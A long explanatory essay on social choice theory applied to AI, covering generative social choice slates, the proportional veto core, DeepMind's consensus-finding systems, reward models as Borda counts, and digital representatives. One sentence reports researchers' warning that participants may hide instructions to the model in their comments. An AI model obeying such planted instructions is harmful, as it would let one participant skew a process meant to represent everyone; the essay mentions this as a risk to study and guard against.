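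The condition also favours specific statements over vague ones. Suppose a slate of two statements must represent two people. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both people rate two vague statements 2. Each person's ratings add up to 4 for the vague pair and 3 for the specific pair. But balanced justified representation counts only each person's rating of the statement assigned to them, so it requires the specific pair. A slate therefore needs less of the bland wording that DeepMind's researchers fear in large groups.

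The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because a group has no claim if even one of its members is satisfied. Fish and colleagues considered a stricter condition, under which no group of n/k people may all prefer the same other statement to the ones they have. Sometimes no slate can meet it. Their counterexample uses two Condorcet cycles. Six people are to be represented by three statements, so each statement stands for two people. Three of the six have cyclic preferences over one set of three statements, and the other three have cyclic preferences over another set. At least one trio gets no more than one of its statements, so two of its members prefer the same alternative, which is enough to violate the condition.

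Balanced justified representation avoids the cycle by measuring everyone's satisfaction against a common level. This requires one person's "excellent" to mean the same as another's, which is the kind of comparison Arrow excluded. The procedure compares levels of satisfaction without adding them up, so it requires more information than rankings but less than a full scale of well-being. Its task is also easier than that of Arrow's rules, because it never has to choose between the statements on the slate.

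### The abortion trial

In August 2024 Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on abortion policy, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for both queries. They recruited 100 US residents who matched the population in gender and 2020 vote. The participants answered open questions, summarised their position in three sentences and rated five example statements. The model used these responses to predict how each participant would rate new statements.

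Generative queries were harder to carry out. GPT-4o wrote good compromises for people with similar views but was poor at identifying those people. The researchers used clustering to find the groups, had the model write a statement for each, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings. Each query therefore compared only a few statements, whereas the proof assumes a search through all possible statements.

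Three of the five statements on the final slate support legal abortion and are hard to tell apart. The fourth supports making abortion illegal in most cases. The fifth expresses discomfort with abortion but accepts it in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, and calls for better education.

A fresh sample of 100 residents then rated the statements on a seven-level scale, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of the 100, 84 gave their assigned statement one of the two highest ratings, with 54 saying it captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 "excellently". Only one person chose a level below "well", the midpoint. Choosing the assignment after seeing the ratings inflates the result somewhat, although the limit of 20 people per statement prevented the researchers from simply giving everyone their favourite. The high ratings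 are stronger evidence for the slate because these residents had not contributed to it.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the original answers and asked it directly for five statements, the resulting slate satisfied 78 people at the same two levels. A difference of six people out of 100 is small, so most of the success seems to come from the model's ability to summarise rather than from the procedure with the proof. Fish and colleagues looked for overlooked groups by testing each slate against the statements on the other. The largest group with a complaint had five members for the procedure's slate and nine for the one requested directly. A valid claim needs 20, so this check found no violation in either.

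The slate includes three similar statements on purpose. Anthropic's team merged duplicate principles, but here the repetition shows that about 60 per cent of participants favour legal abortion. It also leaves less room for other views. The favourite of about eight original participants was an example statement that would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards, and no statement on the slate closely resembles it. A group of eight is too small to be guaranteed a statement on a slate of five, but would be guaranteed one on a slate of 13 if its members agreed on it. The theory takes the number of statements as given, so whoever sets that number also decides how small a minority can be and still be guaranteed representation.

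The statements in a slate like this contradict each other, so the slate describes opinion without settling what the law should be. A legislature could reach a decision by counting the three statements in favour of legal abortion against the other two, but that would be a majority vote in which each statement counts as the vote of the group it represents.

### How many people fit in one query

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, which was a problem for both the theory and the trial. Suppose again that five statements must represent 100 people, and that a generative query can cover at most 16 people. Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure can then guarantee balanced justified representation, however many queries it makes.

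In one construction, a popular statement pleases all 100 people, but every set of 16 people also has a private statement that pleases only them. When the procedure asks about any 16 people, their private statement is a correct answer because they like it as much as the popular one. The procedure may therefore return five private statements and never the popular one. Those five please at most 80 people, leaving at least 20 without a statement they like, although all of them would have liked the popular one.

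Somewhat larger queries do not help much. If ten statements must represent 10,000 people and each query can cover 1,250 of them, a procedure may need more than 10³⁵ queries to guarantee the condition.

Real opinions are unlikely to be so disorderly, since few random sets of 16 Americans share a view on abortion that nobody else holds. Fish and colleagues measure the disorder with the VC dimension, a number from learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest set of people in which every subset has a statement that satisfies exactly that subset. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements closer to their own position, the VC dimension is only four. When the VC dimension is finite, the procedure can use random samples of people in its queries and still satisfy the condition with high probability. The sample size it needs does not depend on the size of the population.

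This resembles Duncan Black's way of avoiding majority cycles, which also relies on orderly opinions, but here nobody has to know the order. However, the sample size grows with the fourth power of the number of statements. Even for five statements and a VC dimension of four, the formula gives several thousand people, multiplied by a constant that Fish and colleagues do not specify. The result is therefore reassuring for a national consultation but offers little assurance to a group of a few hundred. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) lists the structure of participants' opinions among the assumptions this research has yet to explore.

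### When the predictions are wrong

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, ask how much of the guarantee remains if the queries are inaccurate. If every predicted rating is within β levels of the true one, their procedure keeps the guarantee with a loss of 2β levels, and they prove that no procedure can do better. On a seven-level scale, errors of up to one level mean that people who could all have had a statement that fit "exceptionally" well may get ones that fit only "very well". If errors can reach three levels, the loss is six levels and nothing is guaranteed. In the abortion trial, GPT-4o was wrong by just under one level on average, so some of its errors must have been larger.

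The same work replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. A group gets words in proportion to its size, so if nine people hold an opinion and one rejects it, nine-tenths of the words go to the nine. Nobody has to guess how many statements a subject requires, although someone still has to set the length limit.

Boehmer and colleagues tested a tool of this kind on three sets of drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from an earlier Polis conversation about Bowling Green. For the Bowling Green comments, the tool's slate was limited to 164 words, or four per person, and scored an average of 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6. A slate that GPT-4o wrote in response to a single request scored 3.06. But GPT-4o, given a different prompt, produced these scores by estimating what people would think, and none of the 41 saw the slate. Boehmer and colleagues say that such tools should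 at most inform political decisions, and warn about bias and about participants who hide instructions to the model in their comments.

Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard for important decisions, under the motto "trust, but verify". People would vote on the finished slate and on statements that participants had written, and would adopt the slate only if the votes revealed no overlooked group. This check uses real votes instead of predictions, but it compares the slate only with the statements on the ballot rather than with every statement that anyone could write.

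A more recent proposal relies even more heavily on predictions. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) consider a chatbot that consults simulated people before it answers a contentious question, such as whether a country should have compulsory military service. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, a few simulations, perhaps ten out of a pool of 1,000, can approximately represent a population of millions. The approximation gets worse as the simulations diverge from the people they imitate, and the experiments measured only how well the ten represented the other simulations. The paper also leaves open how the chatbot should turn ten replies into one answer, a step that would require choosing between them.

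### A veto in proportion to numbers

Chooi and colleagues keep the Habermas Machine's aim of finding one statement but object to its voting rule, the Schulze method, because it lets a bare majority override everyone else. They consider this an odd way to identify common ground, even if it may be acceptable in an election. They propose choosing from the proportional veto core instead.

Voting by veto is older than language models. Mueller introduced it in 1978 to protect individuals from unfair treatment, and Moulin extended it to groups in 1981 (*Computing the proportional veto core*, 2020). Researchers have since applied it to the siting of wind farms and the management of spent nuclear fuel, according to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026).

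A group of voters can block a statement if there is a set of other statements that every member prefers to it, and this set is large enough. Its share of all the statements must be greater than one minus the group's share of the voters. The veto core consists of the statements that no group can block. With ten voters and ten equally weighted statements, the requirements are:

| Voters in the group | Share of statements they must all prefer | Number of statements |
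|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 90% | 10, which is impossible |
| 2 | More than 80% | 9 |
| 3 | More than 70% | 8 |
| 6 | More than 40% | 5 |
| 10 | More than 0% | 1 |

Three voters in ten can therefore block a statement if all three prefer the same eight statements to it. Roughly, a group can rule out the same share of the statements as its share of the voters, if its members agree on which ones are worst. Majorities keep a good deal of power, since any simple majority can veto half of the candidates (*Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, 2018).

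With a finite list of equally weighted statements, the veto core always contains at least one. Nine voters can find one among ten statements by taking turns striking out their least favourite of those remaining, until one survives. To block the survivor, three of the voters would need seven statements that they all prefer to it. But each of the three struck out a statement that they liked less than the survivor. Excluding those three statements and the survivor itself leaves only six, so the three voters can't block it.

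The earlier example of 23 voters shows how the veto core deals with a majority cycle. With three alternatives, a group of voters can block an alternative they all rank last if the group includes more than a third of the voters, which here means at least eight. Eleven voters rank A last and eight rank B last, so both are blocked. Only four rank C last. Voters could also block C by agreeing that a single alternative is better, but this would take 16 of them, and only 13 prefer B to C. C is therefore the only alternative in the veto core, whereas the Schulze method elects B.

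If A is taken off the list, any majority can block one of the two remaining alternatives, and the 13 voters who prefer B to C block C. The result changes from C to B, even though the voters had already rejected A. The veto core avoids cycles, but its result still depends on losing alternatives, much as it does with the Schulze method and the Borda count. Strictly speaking, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the veto core, because the theorem is about collective rankings and the veto core only separates the statements that a group can block from those that it can't.

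### Ninety-nine neutral statements and one insult

Chooi and colleagues compare the two rules using a language model that writes neutral summaries but insults a minority one time in a hundred. The system draws 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one insult. If 51 of 100 voters slightly prefer the insult and the other 49 find it offensive, the insult beats every neutral statement by 51 to 49, so the Schulze method elects it.

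Under the veto core, the 49 can block the insult if they all prefer more than 51 per cent of the statements to it. They prefer 99 per cent, so they can block it, and even two of them would be enough. The 51 can't block the neutral statements, because they would all have to prefer more than 49 per cent of the list, and the only statement they all prefer is the insult, which makes up 1 per cent.

The Schulze method fails here because it is independent of clones, the property for which DeepMind chose it, so the 99 near-copies count for no more than one statement. In the veto core, repetition counts as evidence that a statement is mainstream. Whether it is good evidence depends on why the model repeats itself.

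### How many statements the guarantee needs

If the number of statements is unlimited, the veto core can be empty, because there may always be another statement that everyone prefers. Chooi and colleagues therefore add a margin, ε, to the share of statements that a group must prefer to a given statement in order to block it. With ε = 0.1, a group of three voters in ten needs to prefer more than 80 per cent of the statements, instead of 70 per cent. A statement's critical ε is the smallest margin at which no group can block it, so lower values are better and zero is the best possible.

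Their algorithm draws many statements from the model, then repeatedly picks a voter at random and removes that voter's least favourite remaining statement until one is left. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the numbers of statements and voter answers it needs grow with 1/ε², regardless of population size. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

For ε = 0.1 and a 95 per cent chance of success, the formula in the proof gives about 10,800 statements. About 30 would be enough to include a suitable statement with the same probability, but too few to identify it. Voters can't pick their least favourite out of 10,000 paragraphs. They could compare statements two at a time instead, but this would take about 58 million comparisons. To get the full guarantee, a system would have to predict most of the voters' answers, but the proof assumes that every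 answer is correct.

Much smaller samples worked well in the researchers' tests, but all the voters were simulated. For each of six political topics, GPT-5 mini simulated 100 people with varied backgrounds, wrote a statement for each, and ranked all the statements from each person's point of view. Each voting rule used only 20 voters and 20 statements. On abortion, the average critical ε was 0.0008 for a rule designed to stay within the veto core, 0.0075 for the Borda count, 0.0108 for the Schulze method and 0.0865 for plurality, which did worse than a statement chosen at random (0.0609). The Schulze method was more than ten times as far from the core as the veto rule, but its average distance was only about one percentage point, and less than half a point on the other five topics. The insult example shows what could happen under the Schulze method, but these tests suggest that such failures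 are uncommon.

Chooi and colleagues also asked a GPT model to write its own common-ground statement on abortion, first for a mixed electorate and then for one made up of conservatives:

| Source of the statement | Critical ε, mixed voters | Critical ε, conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model that knew only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model that saw 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
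| Model that also saw the voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model that saw descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The model's statements suited the mixed electorate well, but for conservatives most of them did worse than a random choice. The researchers had expected this, since companies train models to suit the general population. A model asked to find a group's common ground may well describe that of a different population.

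Several statements can have a critical ε of zero, and the veto core doesn't determine which of them to choose. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest Borda score. Voters might also misreport their preferences, for example by saving their veto for a statement that others might not veto. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which uses similar blocking rights to define collective consent, assumes that voters are truthful and leaves their incentives to future research.

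### Choosing the distribution of statements

Whether a group can block a statement depends partly on what share of the list it prefers to that statement, so the result depends on how often the model writes each kind. If the frequencies in the insult example are reversed, so that the list has 99 insults and one neutral statement, two voters out of 100 who prefer the insults can block the neutral statement. The other 98 prefer only 1 per cent of the list to the insults and would need more than 2 per cent to block them, so an insult wins.

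Less extreme distributions can also decide the outcome. Suppose that 60 people belong to one camp and 40 to another. Each camp likes its own statements best, compromises second and the other camp's statements least, and sees no difference between statements of the same kind. The preferences are the same in every row of this table:

| Statements for the camp of 60 | Compromises | Statements for the camp of 40 | What remains in the veto core |
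|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | Statements for the camp of 60 |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | Compromises |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | Statements for the camp of 40 |

The smaller camp can block the larger camp's statements only if those statements make up less than 40 per cent of the total. In the first row the larger camp's statements make up 60 per cent, so the veto core gives the same result as majority rule. In the last row the smaller camp wins because its statements are too numerous for the larger camp to veto. An organiser could produce this result by adding more of the smaller camp's statements, much as Dowding's organiser did with the list of drinks. With a language model, changing the prompt might be enough.

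Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution must be "carefully chosen to be broadly acceptable to the voters". They suggest that a language model's ordinary output may often be neutral enough. This output could perhaps come from a base model, which has not yet been trained to be an assistant and seems to be politically more moderate. Developers could also train a model for this purpose. In their own tests, the researchers drew voters at random and had the model write a statement from each one's perspective.

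Drawing voters at random is the easiest of these to defend, because it gives each view weight in proportion to the number of people who hold it. But if each simulated voter argues only for their own side, the distribution will look like the first row of the table, and a minority of 40 per cent will have no effective veto. If the prompt also tells voters to look for something their opponents could accept, the distribution may look more like the second row.

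## Adding up scores instead of rankings

The proportional veto core, the Schulze method and the Borda count all start from rankings, and under all three a losing alternative can change the result. A language model that reads a citizen's own words might also detect how strongly that person feels, and some researchers hope that Arrow's theorem would then not apply to AI systems. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, writes that the theorem results from constraints that "may not apply to AI systems", including the constraint that people's preferences cannot be compared. RAIR Lab's *Surmounting Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, a short project page, states the goal of creating an AI system that would overcome the theorem in collaboration with humans, but gives no method.

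### What comparable scores make possible

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that replacing rankings with scores doesn't escape Arrow's theorem unless one person's scores can be compared with another's. A scale of satisfaction, like a scale of temperature, has an arbitrary zero and unit. If nobody can say how one person's scale relates to another's, a rule has to give the same result whenever someone switches to a different scale. Independence of irrelevant alternatives also requires the rule to rank x and y using only the scores for x and y. But a person who scores x at 10 and y at 0 could switch to a scale on which those scores become 6 and 5. The rule must treat both pairs of scores alike, so it can use only their order, and Arrow's proof applies as before.

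If the scores are comparable between people, adding them up meets all of Arrow's conditions, with scores in place of rankings. As with total agreement in Polis, there are no cycles and no third alternative can affect the order of x and y. If everyone prefers x to y, x has the higher total, and nobody is a dictator. Even if we can tell only who is worst off under each alternative, and not by how much, we can meet the conditions by ranking the alternatives by the score of their worst-off person.

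So the hope has a sound basis in theory. The difficulty is in finding the common scale.

### Three citizens, two scales

Suppose three citizens score two policies from 0 to 10:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First citizen | 10 | 0 |
| Second citizen | 2 | 6 |
| Third citizen | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 12 |

A wins. But perhaps the first citizen just likes extreme numbers. We could correct for this by rescaling each person's scores so that their lowest is 0 and their highest is 1. B then wins by 2 to 1. With only two alternatives, this correction turns the scores into an ordinary majority vote.

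The raw totals are closer to the truth if policy B is a road through the first citizen's house, and the stretched totals are closer if all three citizens have about the same at stake. The scores are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to decide which scale is right, and whoever picks the scale determines which policy wins.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding up scores. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) summarises his theorem as showing that a social preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if it obeys the standard axioms for choice under risk and is indifferent whenever everyone is. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Stretching the scales amounts to giving the first citizen's points a weight of 1/10 and the others' a weight of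 1/4, so the choice between A and B depends entirely on the weights.

Stretching also makes the result depend on irrelevant alternatives again. Suppose we add a policy C that the second citizen scores 10 and the others score 0, and a policy D that the third citizen scores 10 and the others score 0. Everyone's scores now run from 0 to 10, so stretching only divides them by ten. A gets 1.4, B gets 1.2, and C and D get 1 each, so adding two losing policies has changed the winner from B to A.

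A language model could look in people's writing for evidence about the right scale. Someone who expects to lose a house has more at stake than someone who expects a slower drive to work. People make such comparisons every day, so it would be odd to call them meaningless. But the model still has to turn the evidence into numbers, and there is no independent measurement to check them against.

### Predicted scores at DeepMind

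The predecessor of the Habermas Machine worked with scores. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 groups, to write opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. As in the later system, a language model wrote 16 candidate statements and a reward model predicted each member's agreement. But instead of a simulated election, a social welfare function combined the members' scores, u₁ to uₙ, into one number for the group:

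W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

The designer chooses α, which sets how much the function cares about inequality. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, the utilitarian choice. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest one matters. This extreme is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by their effect on the worst-off. At α = 1, where the formula breaks down, the geometric mean takes its place. Here are two statements and a group of three:

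| | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the three members | 7, 7, 1 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Average (α = 0) | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Lowest score (α → ∞) | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Each function relies on a different comparison between people. The average treats one member's extra point as equal to another's. Using the lowest score assumes that one member's 1 really is worse than another's 4. The geometric mean ranks the options in the same order if someone doubles all their scores, but it needs a zero that means the same for everybody. Bakker and colleagues wrote that they assumed comparable preferences "for simplicity".

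The reward model's training makes this assumption harder to defend. Participants rated statements on a seven-point scale, but the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained the model to predict which statement in each pair a person had rated higher. A pair rated 7 and 1 got the same label as a pair rated 6 and 4. The gap between two predicted scores therefore mainly reflects the model's confidence about which statement the person prefers. Someone who writes a clear, conventional opinion may be easier to predict, and so get more weight in the average, than someone who feels strongly but writes vaguely.

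Such training can pick up some information about strength of preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that people choose more consistently when the difference between two options is large, so how often they choose each one gives some indication of the size of that difference. But in many datasets each comparison occurs only once, so this frequency can't be measured.

On questions that had divided a group, selecting statements by their predicted average produced one that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8 per cent of rounds, compared with 31.9 per cent when the same model wrote statements without the selection step. The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. The only clear result was the reverse of the expected one, as the least satisfied member tended to give higher ratings to statements chosen for the highest average than to those chosen for the best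 lowest score. Bakker and colleagues suspect that raising the average already helps the least satisfied member. Another possible reason is that the lowest score depends on a single prediction, so one error can decide it. Conflicts like the one between X and Y may also be rare among 16 statements from the same model.

### The reward for exaggerating

Tessler and colleagues preferred rankings to scores in the Habermas Machine because they doubted that scores are comparable between people and thought participants might overstate their feelings to gain an advantage.

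In the example of the three citizens, the two who prefer B could report 0 for A and 10 for B. B would win by 20 to 10, and the first citizen, who already uses the whole scale, could do nothing to change the result. If everyone learns to exaggerate like this, the totals only reflect how many people prefer each option. In a system that reads free text, people would exaggerate in words, perhaps by calling a parking charge a catastrophe.

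People can still gain by misreporting their preferences when they submit rankings, as the theologians at Dowding's drinks party could. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three alternatives can win, every non-dictatorial rule for picking one winner from rankings sometimes lets someone gain this way. But a ranking limits what a person can misreport. Wojtowicz and colleagues go further and reduce each person's preferences to a vote for one of two options on each question that the AI system will face. Under suitable rules for counting those votes, nobody gains by misreporting, but the votes contain no information about how strong anyone's preferences are.

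Eckersley thinks the need for honest reporting might not apply to AI systems either. This need isn't one of Arrow's conditions, and it becomes more pressing when the strength of people's preferences counts. A system that inferred strength from behaviour people had no reason to fake would be less vulnerable to dishonesty, at least until they found out how it worked.

### Preference training as a Borda count

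Companies that train chatbots on human feedback also combine preferences when they fit a reward model, usually without choosing a welfare function. The usual reward model follows a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which r is a response's score:

probability that a rater prefers y to z = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. The formula suits raters who are all trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. If the raters want different things, the fitted scores are a compromise between them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that these scores rank responses by their Borda count.

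Fitting adjusts the scores until each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates. Suppose the 23 voters from the start are comparing three chatbot responses, A, B and C. Over its two contests, C wins 15 + 10 = 25 of 46 votes, while B wins 24 and A wins 20. These totals are also their Borda points, so training would favour the Borda winner, C.

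The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses and a reward model that can give any response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The paper also notes that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. This turns the rule into Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Copeland's rule produces a three-way tie for the 23 voters.

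A reward model's scores thus look like measurements of strength but come largely from counting wins. They don't provide the comparable information that Sen's escape requires, and they share the Borda count's dependence on losing alternatives. Halpern and colleagues stress the case of near-duplicates. If the chatbot writes ten paraphrases of one answer, every other answer's average depends heavily on how it compares with that answer.

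Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate another problem using the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20 per cent who need it and minus 1 point to everyone else. The average user gains 1.2 points from it, but 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving it out, so training removes it. No method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average scores, even with unlimited data. The order learned from comparisons does match the order by average score if people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues also acknowledge that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be a safeguard when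 the people who hold them want something dangerous.

### Overruling everyone

The Borda count at least respects unanimous preferences. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that training a linear reward model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, may fail to respect them.

Suppose responses have two features, detail and warmth. Two-thirds of raters like both equally, and the other third dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Response a has detail 2 and warmth 1, b has 1 and 1, and c has 0 and 0. The majority ranks them a, b, c, and the minority ranks them in reverse. The best compromise spaces their scores evenly, which a linear model can do only by giving detail a positive weight and warmth none. Suppose we add a variant of c with slightly less detail and an increase in warmth twice as large. Everyone prefers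 it to c, the majority because the added warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the minority because it is less detailed. But the fitted model gives warmth almost no weight, so it scores the variant below c. Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of a and b so that the weights hardly change.

This violates the weak Pareto condition, which almost nobody proposes giving up. Training may also produce a different order from the majority's, even when majority preferences form a consistent order that the model could reproduce. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both failures. It considers only rankings that a linear model can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference, then uses Copeland scores to choose among them.

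The proof uses a simple model, whereas real reward models are large neural networks. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that the Pareto failure can persist with more flexible formulas and with small neural networks. They also show that linear models satisfy the Pareto condition when the training comparisons are of equal length and spread evenly over all directions in feature space. This case is idealised, but it suggests that choosing the data carefully could help. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that produces fewer violations than the standard linear method.

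This doesn't show that violations are common in commercial chatbots, and thousands of raters are rarely unanimous anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned about training on a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where each principle is treated as a voter. In that case, a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could still get the higher score.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

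In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much satisfaction users can lose through such training. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, someone picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3 per cent of the time.

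If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The proof uses a small, intense minority. Suppose 9 per cent of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 91 per cent value a at 0 and everything else at 0.04. The minority nearly always chooses a. The majority barely notices the difference and chooses a almost half the time. Overall, every comparison splits about evenly, so the data give no sign that a is special, although its average utility is 0.09 and that of the others is under 0.04.

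Standard training has a worse guarantee. In the simplest setting, its distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or about 6.4 at β = 5. Developers usually also keep the trained model close to its original behaviour, and the worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning, searches for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats on average, and it achieves the best possible guarantee in both settings. Asking each person more questions might reveal the intense minority, because the same people would keep choosing a. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions would be enough.

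These results assume the common scale that was missing for the three citizens. If we rescaled everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, the 91 per cent would value everything except a at 1, and a would become the worst response by far. Distortion can't show whether a scale is right, because it measures how much a method loses once that scale is assumed.

### Mishra's two theorems

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes that no democratic process can align a model with everyone through human feedback. The first part of the argument applies Arrow's theorem to raters' rankings, which is correct for training on comparisons. It is also compatible with Eckersley's point, which concerns systems that have comparable scores. But Mishra infers that no unique voting rule lets developers respect democratic norms by treating all raters the same. Many rules, including the Borda count,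 treat all raters the same. Arrow's theorem shows that each of them breaks some other condition, usually independence, which Mackie doesn't think is worth keeping. Mishra's proposal that developers disclose their voting rule is still a good one, since the rule can decide the result.

The second part uses Sen's liberal paradox, also from 1970. Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each controls their own reading, nobody reading beats Prude reading, and Lewd reading beats nobody reading. But both prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, which completes a cycle. So no rule can always respect unanimous preferences while giving even two people control over their private affairs.

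Mishra's example doesn't produce the paradox. Rater A ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Both prefer 3 to 1, and B, who has the right to decide between 2 and 3, prefers 2, so the order 2, 3, 1 meets every condition. Giving A the right to decide between 1 and 2 would create a cycle, but it is hard to see why a chatbot's statements to everyone about a party should count as A's private matter.

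Where behaviour can differ between users, developers can often respect private choices through settings. Lewd's chatbot could write erotica while Prude's refused. Both might still prefer that Prude had the erotica, but most people would happily ignore that unanimous preference. Sen's theorem also shows only that the conflict arises for some preferences, so it doesn't support Mishra's claim that a universally aligned model will always violate someone's private preferences. The theorem is still an obstacle for a single model that must behave identically towards everyone, and comparable scores don't remove it. Adding up scores respects unanimity but can override private choices, so Lewd may be denied the erotica if Prude's disgust outweighs Lewd's pleasure.

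Eckersley also argues that better measurement wouldn't solve everything. Some decisions, such as how to divide a medical budget, affect which people will exist, and future people can't submit scores. A system that maximises total wellbeing will choose a vast population with lives barely worth living over a smaller, very happy one. A system that maximises the average can count adding happy people as a loss because they are slightly less happy than the rest. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome consequences like these. Eckersley would rather have AI systems leave some comparisons undecided and ask for human supervision. In any cycle, at least two comparisons must stay undecided, because if only one did, the others would settle it.

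## Digital representatives that vote for citizens

Voting rules need rankings or scores from citizens, and few people have time to supply them for hundreds of policies. César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed in a 2018 TED talk that software should do it for them. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he attributes the problem to limited "cognitive bandwidth" rather than a lack of communication, and imagines a small software agent that answers questions on its owner's behalf. The stated aim on the project's website, *Augmented Democracy*, is to let people participate directly in a large volume of decisions. A digital representative is an AI model built to express or predict one citizen's preferences.

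### Voting on policies instead of parties

Parties offer bundles of policies, and a voter who likes most of a programme has to accept the rest. With a digital representative, each citizen could vote on every policy separately. This can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five voters care equally about three issues, and each votes for the party they agree with on most of them:

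| | Taxes | Schools | Transport | Party vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| Second voter | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| Third voter | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| Fourth voter | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Fifth voter | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Majority | Blue | Blue | Blue | Red |

A party can win an election even when a majority of voters prefers the opposing party's policy on every issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, and it is a good argument for unbundling party platforms so that citizens can vote on each issue separately.

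But programmes also keep policies consistent with one another. If citizens vote separately on taxes and spending, majorities may approve a tax cut and a new hospital that the remaining taxes can't pay for, much as Ana, Ben and Carla accepted two principles and rejected what followed from them. The agents could instead vote on whole packages. Accepting or rejecting each of 67 policies gives about 1.5 × 10²⁰ possible packages, too many for a person to compare but perhaps not for software that can generalise. Arrow's theorem would then apply, with each package as an alternative.

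### The Brazilian experiment

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) is the best-known test of the idea. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers on a website called Brazucracia compared pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. One pair was clean energy and a programme of subsidised pharmacies. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals, so the average participant judged about 33 of the 2,211 possible pairs.

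The researchers fine-tuned six small language models, which means they continued the models' training on new examples. Each example described a participant's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, and gave one of that person's choices. After training on half of the participants, the models predicted the choices of the other half. The best, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon scored about 70 per cent, and guessing would score 50.

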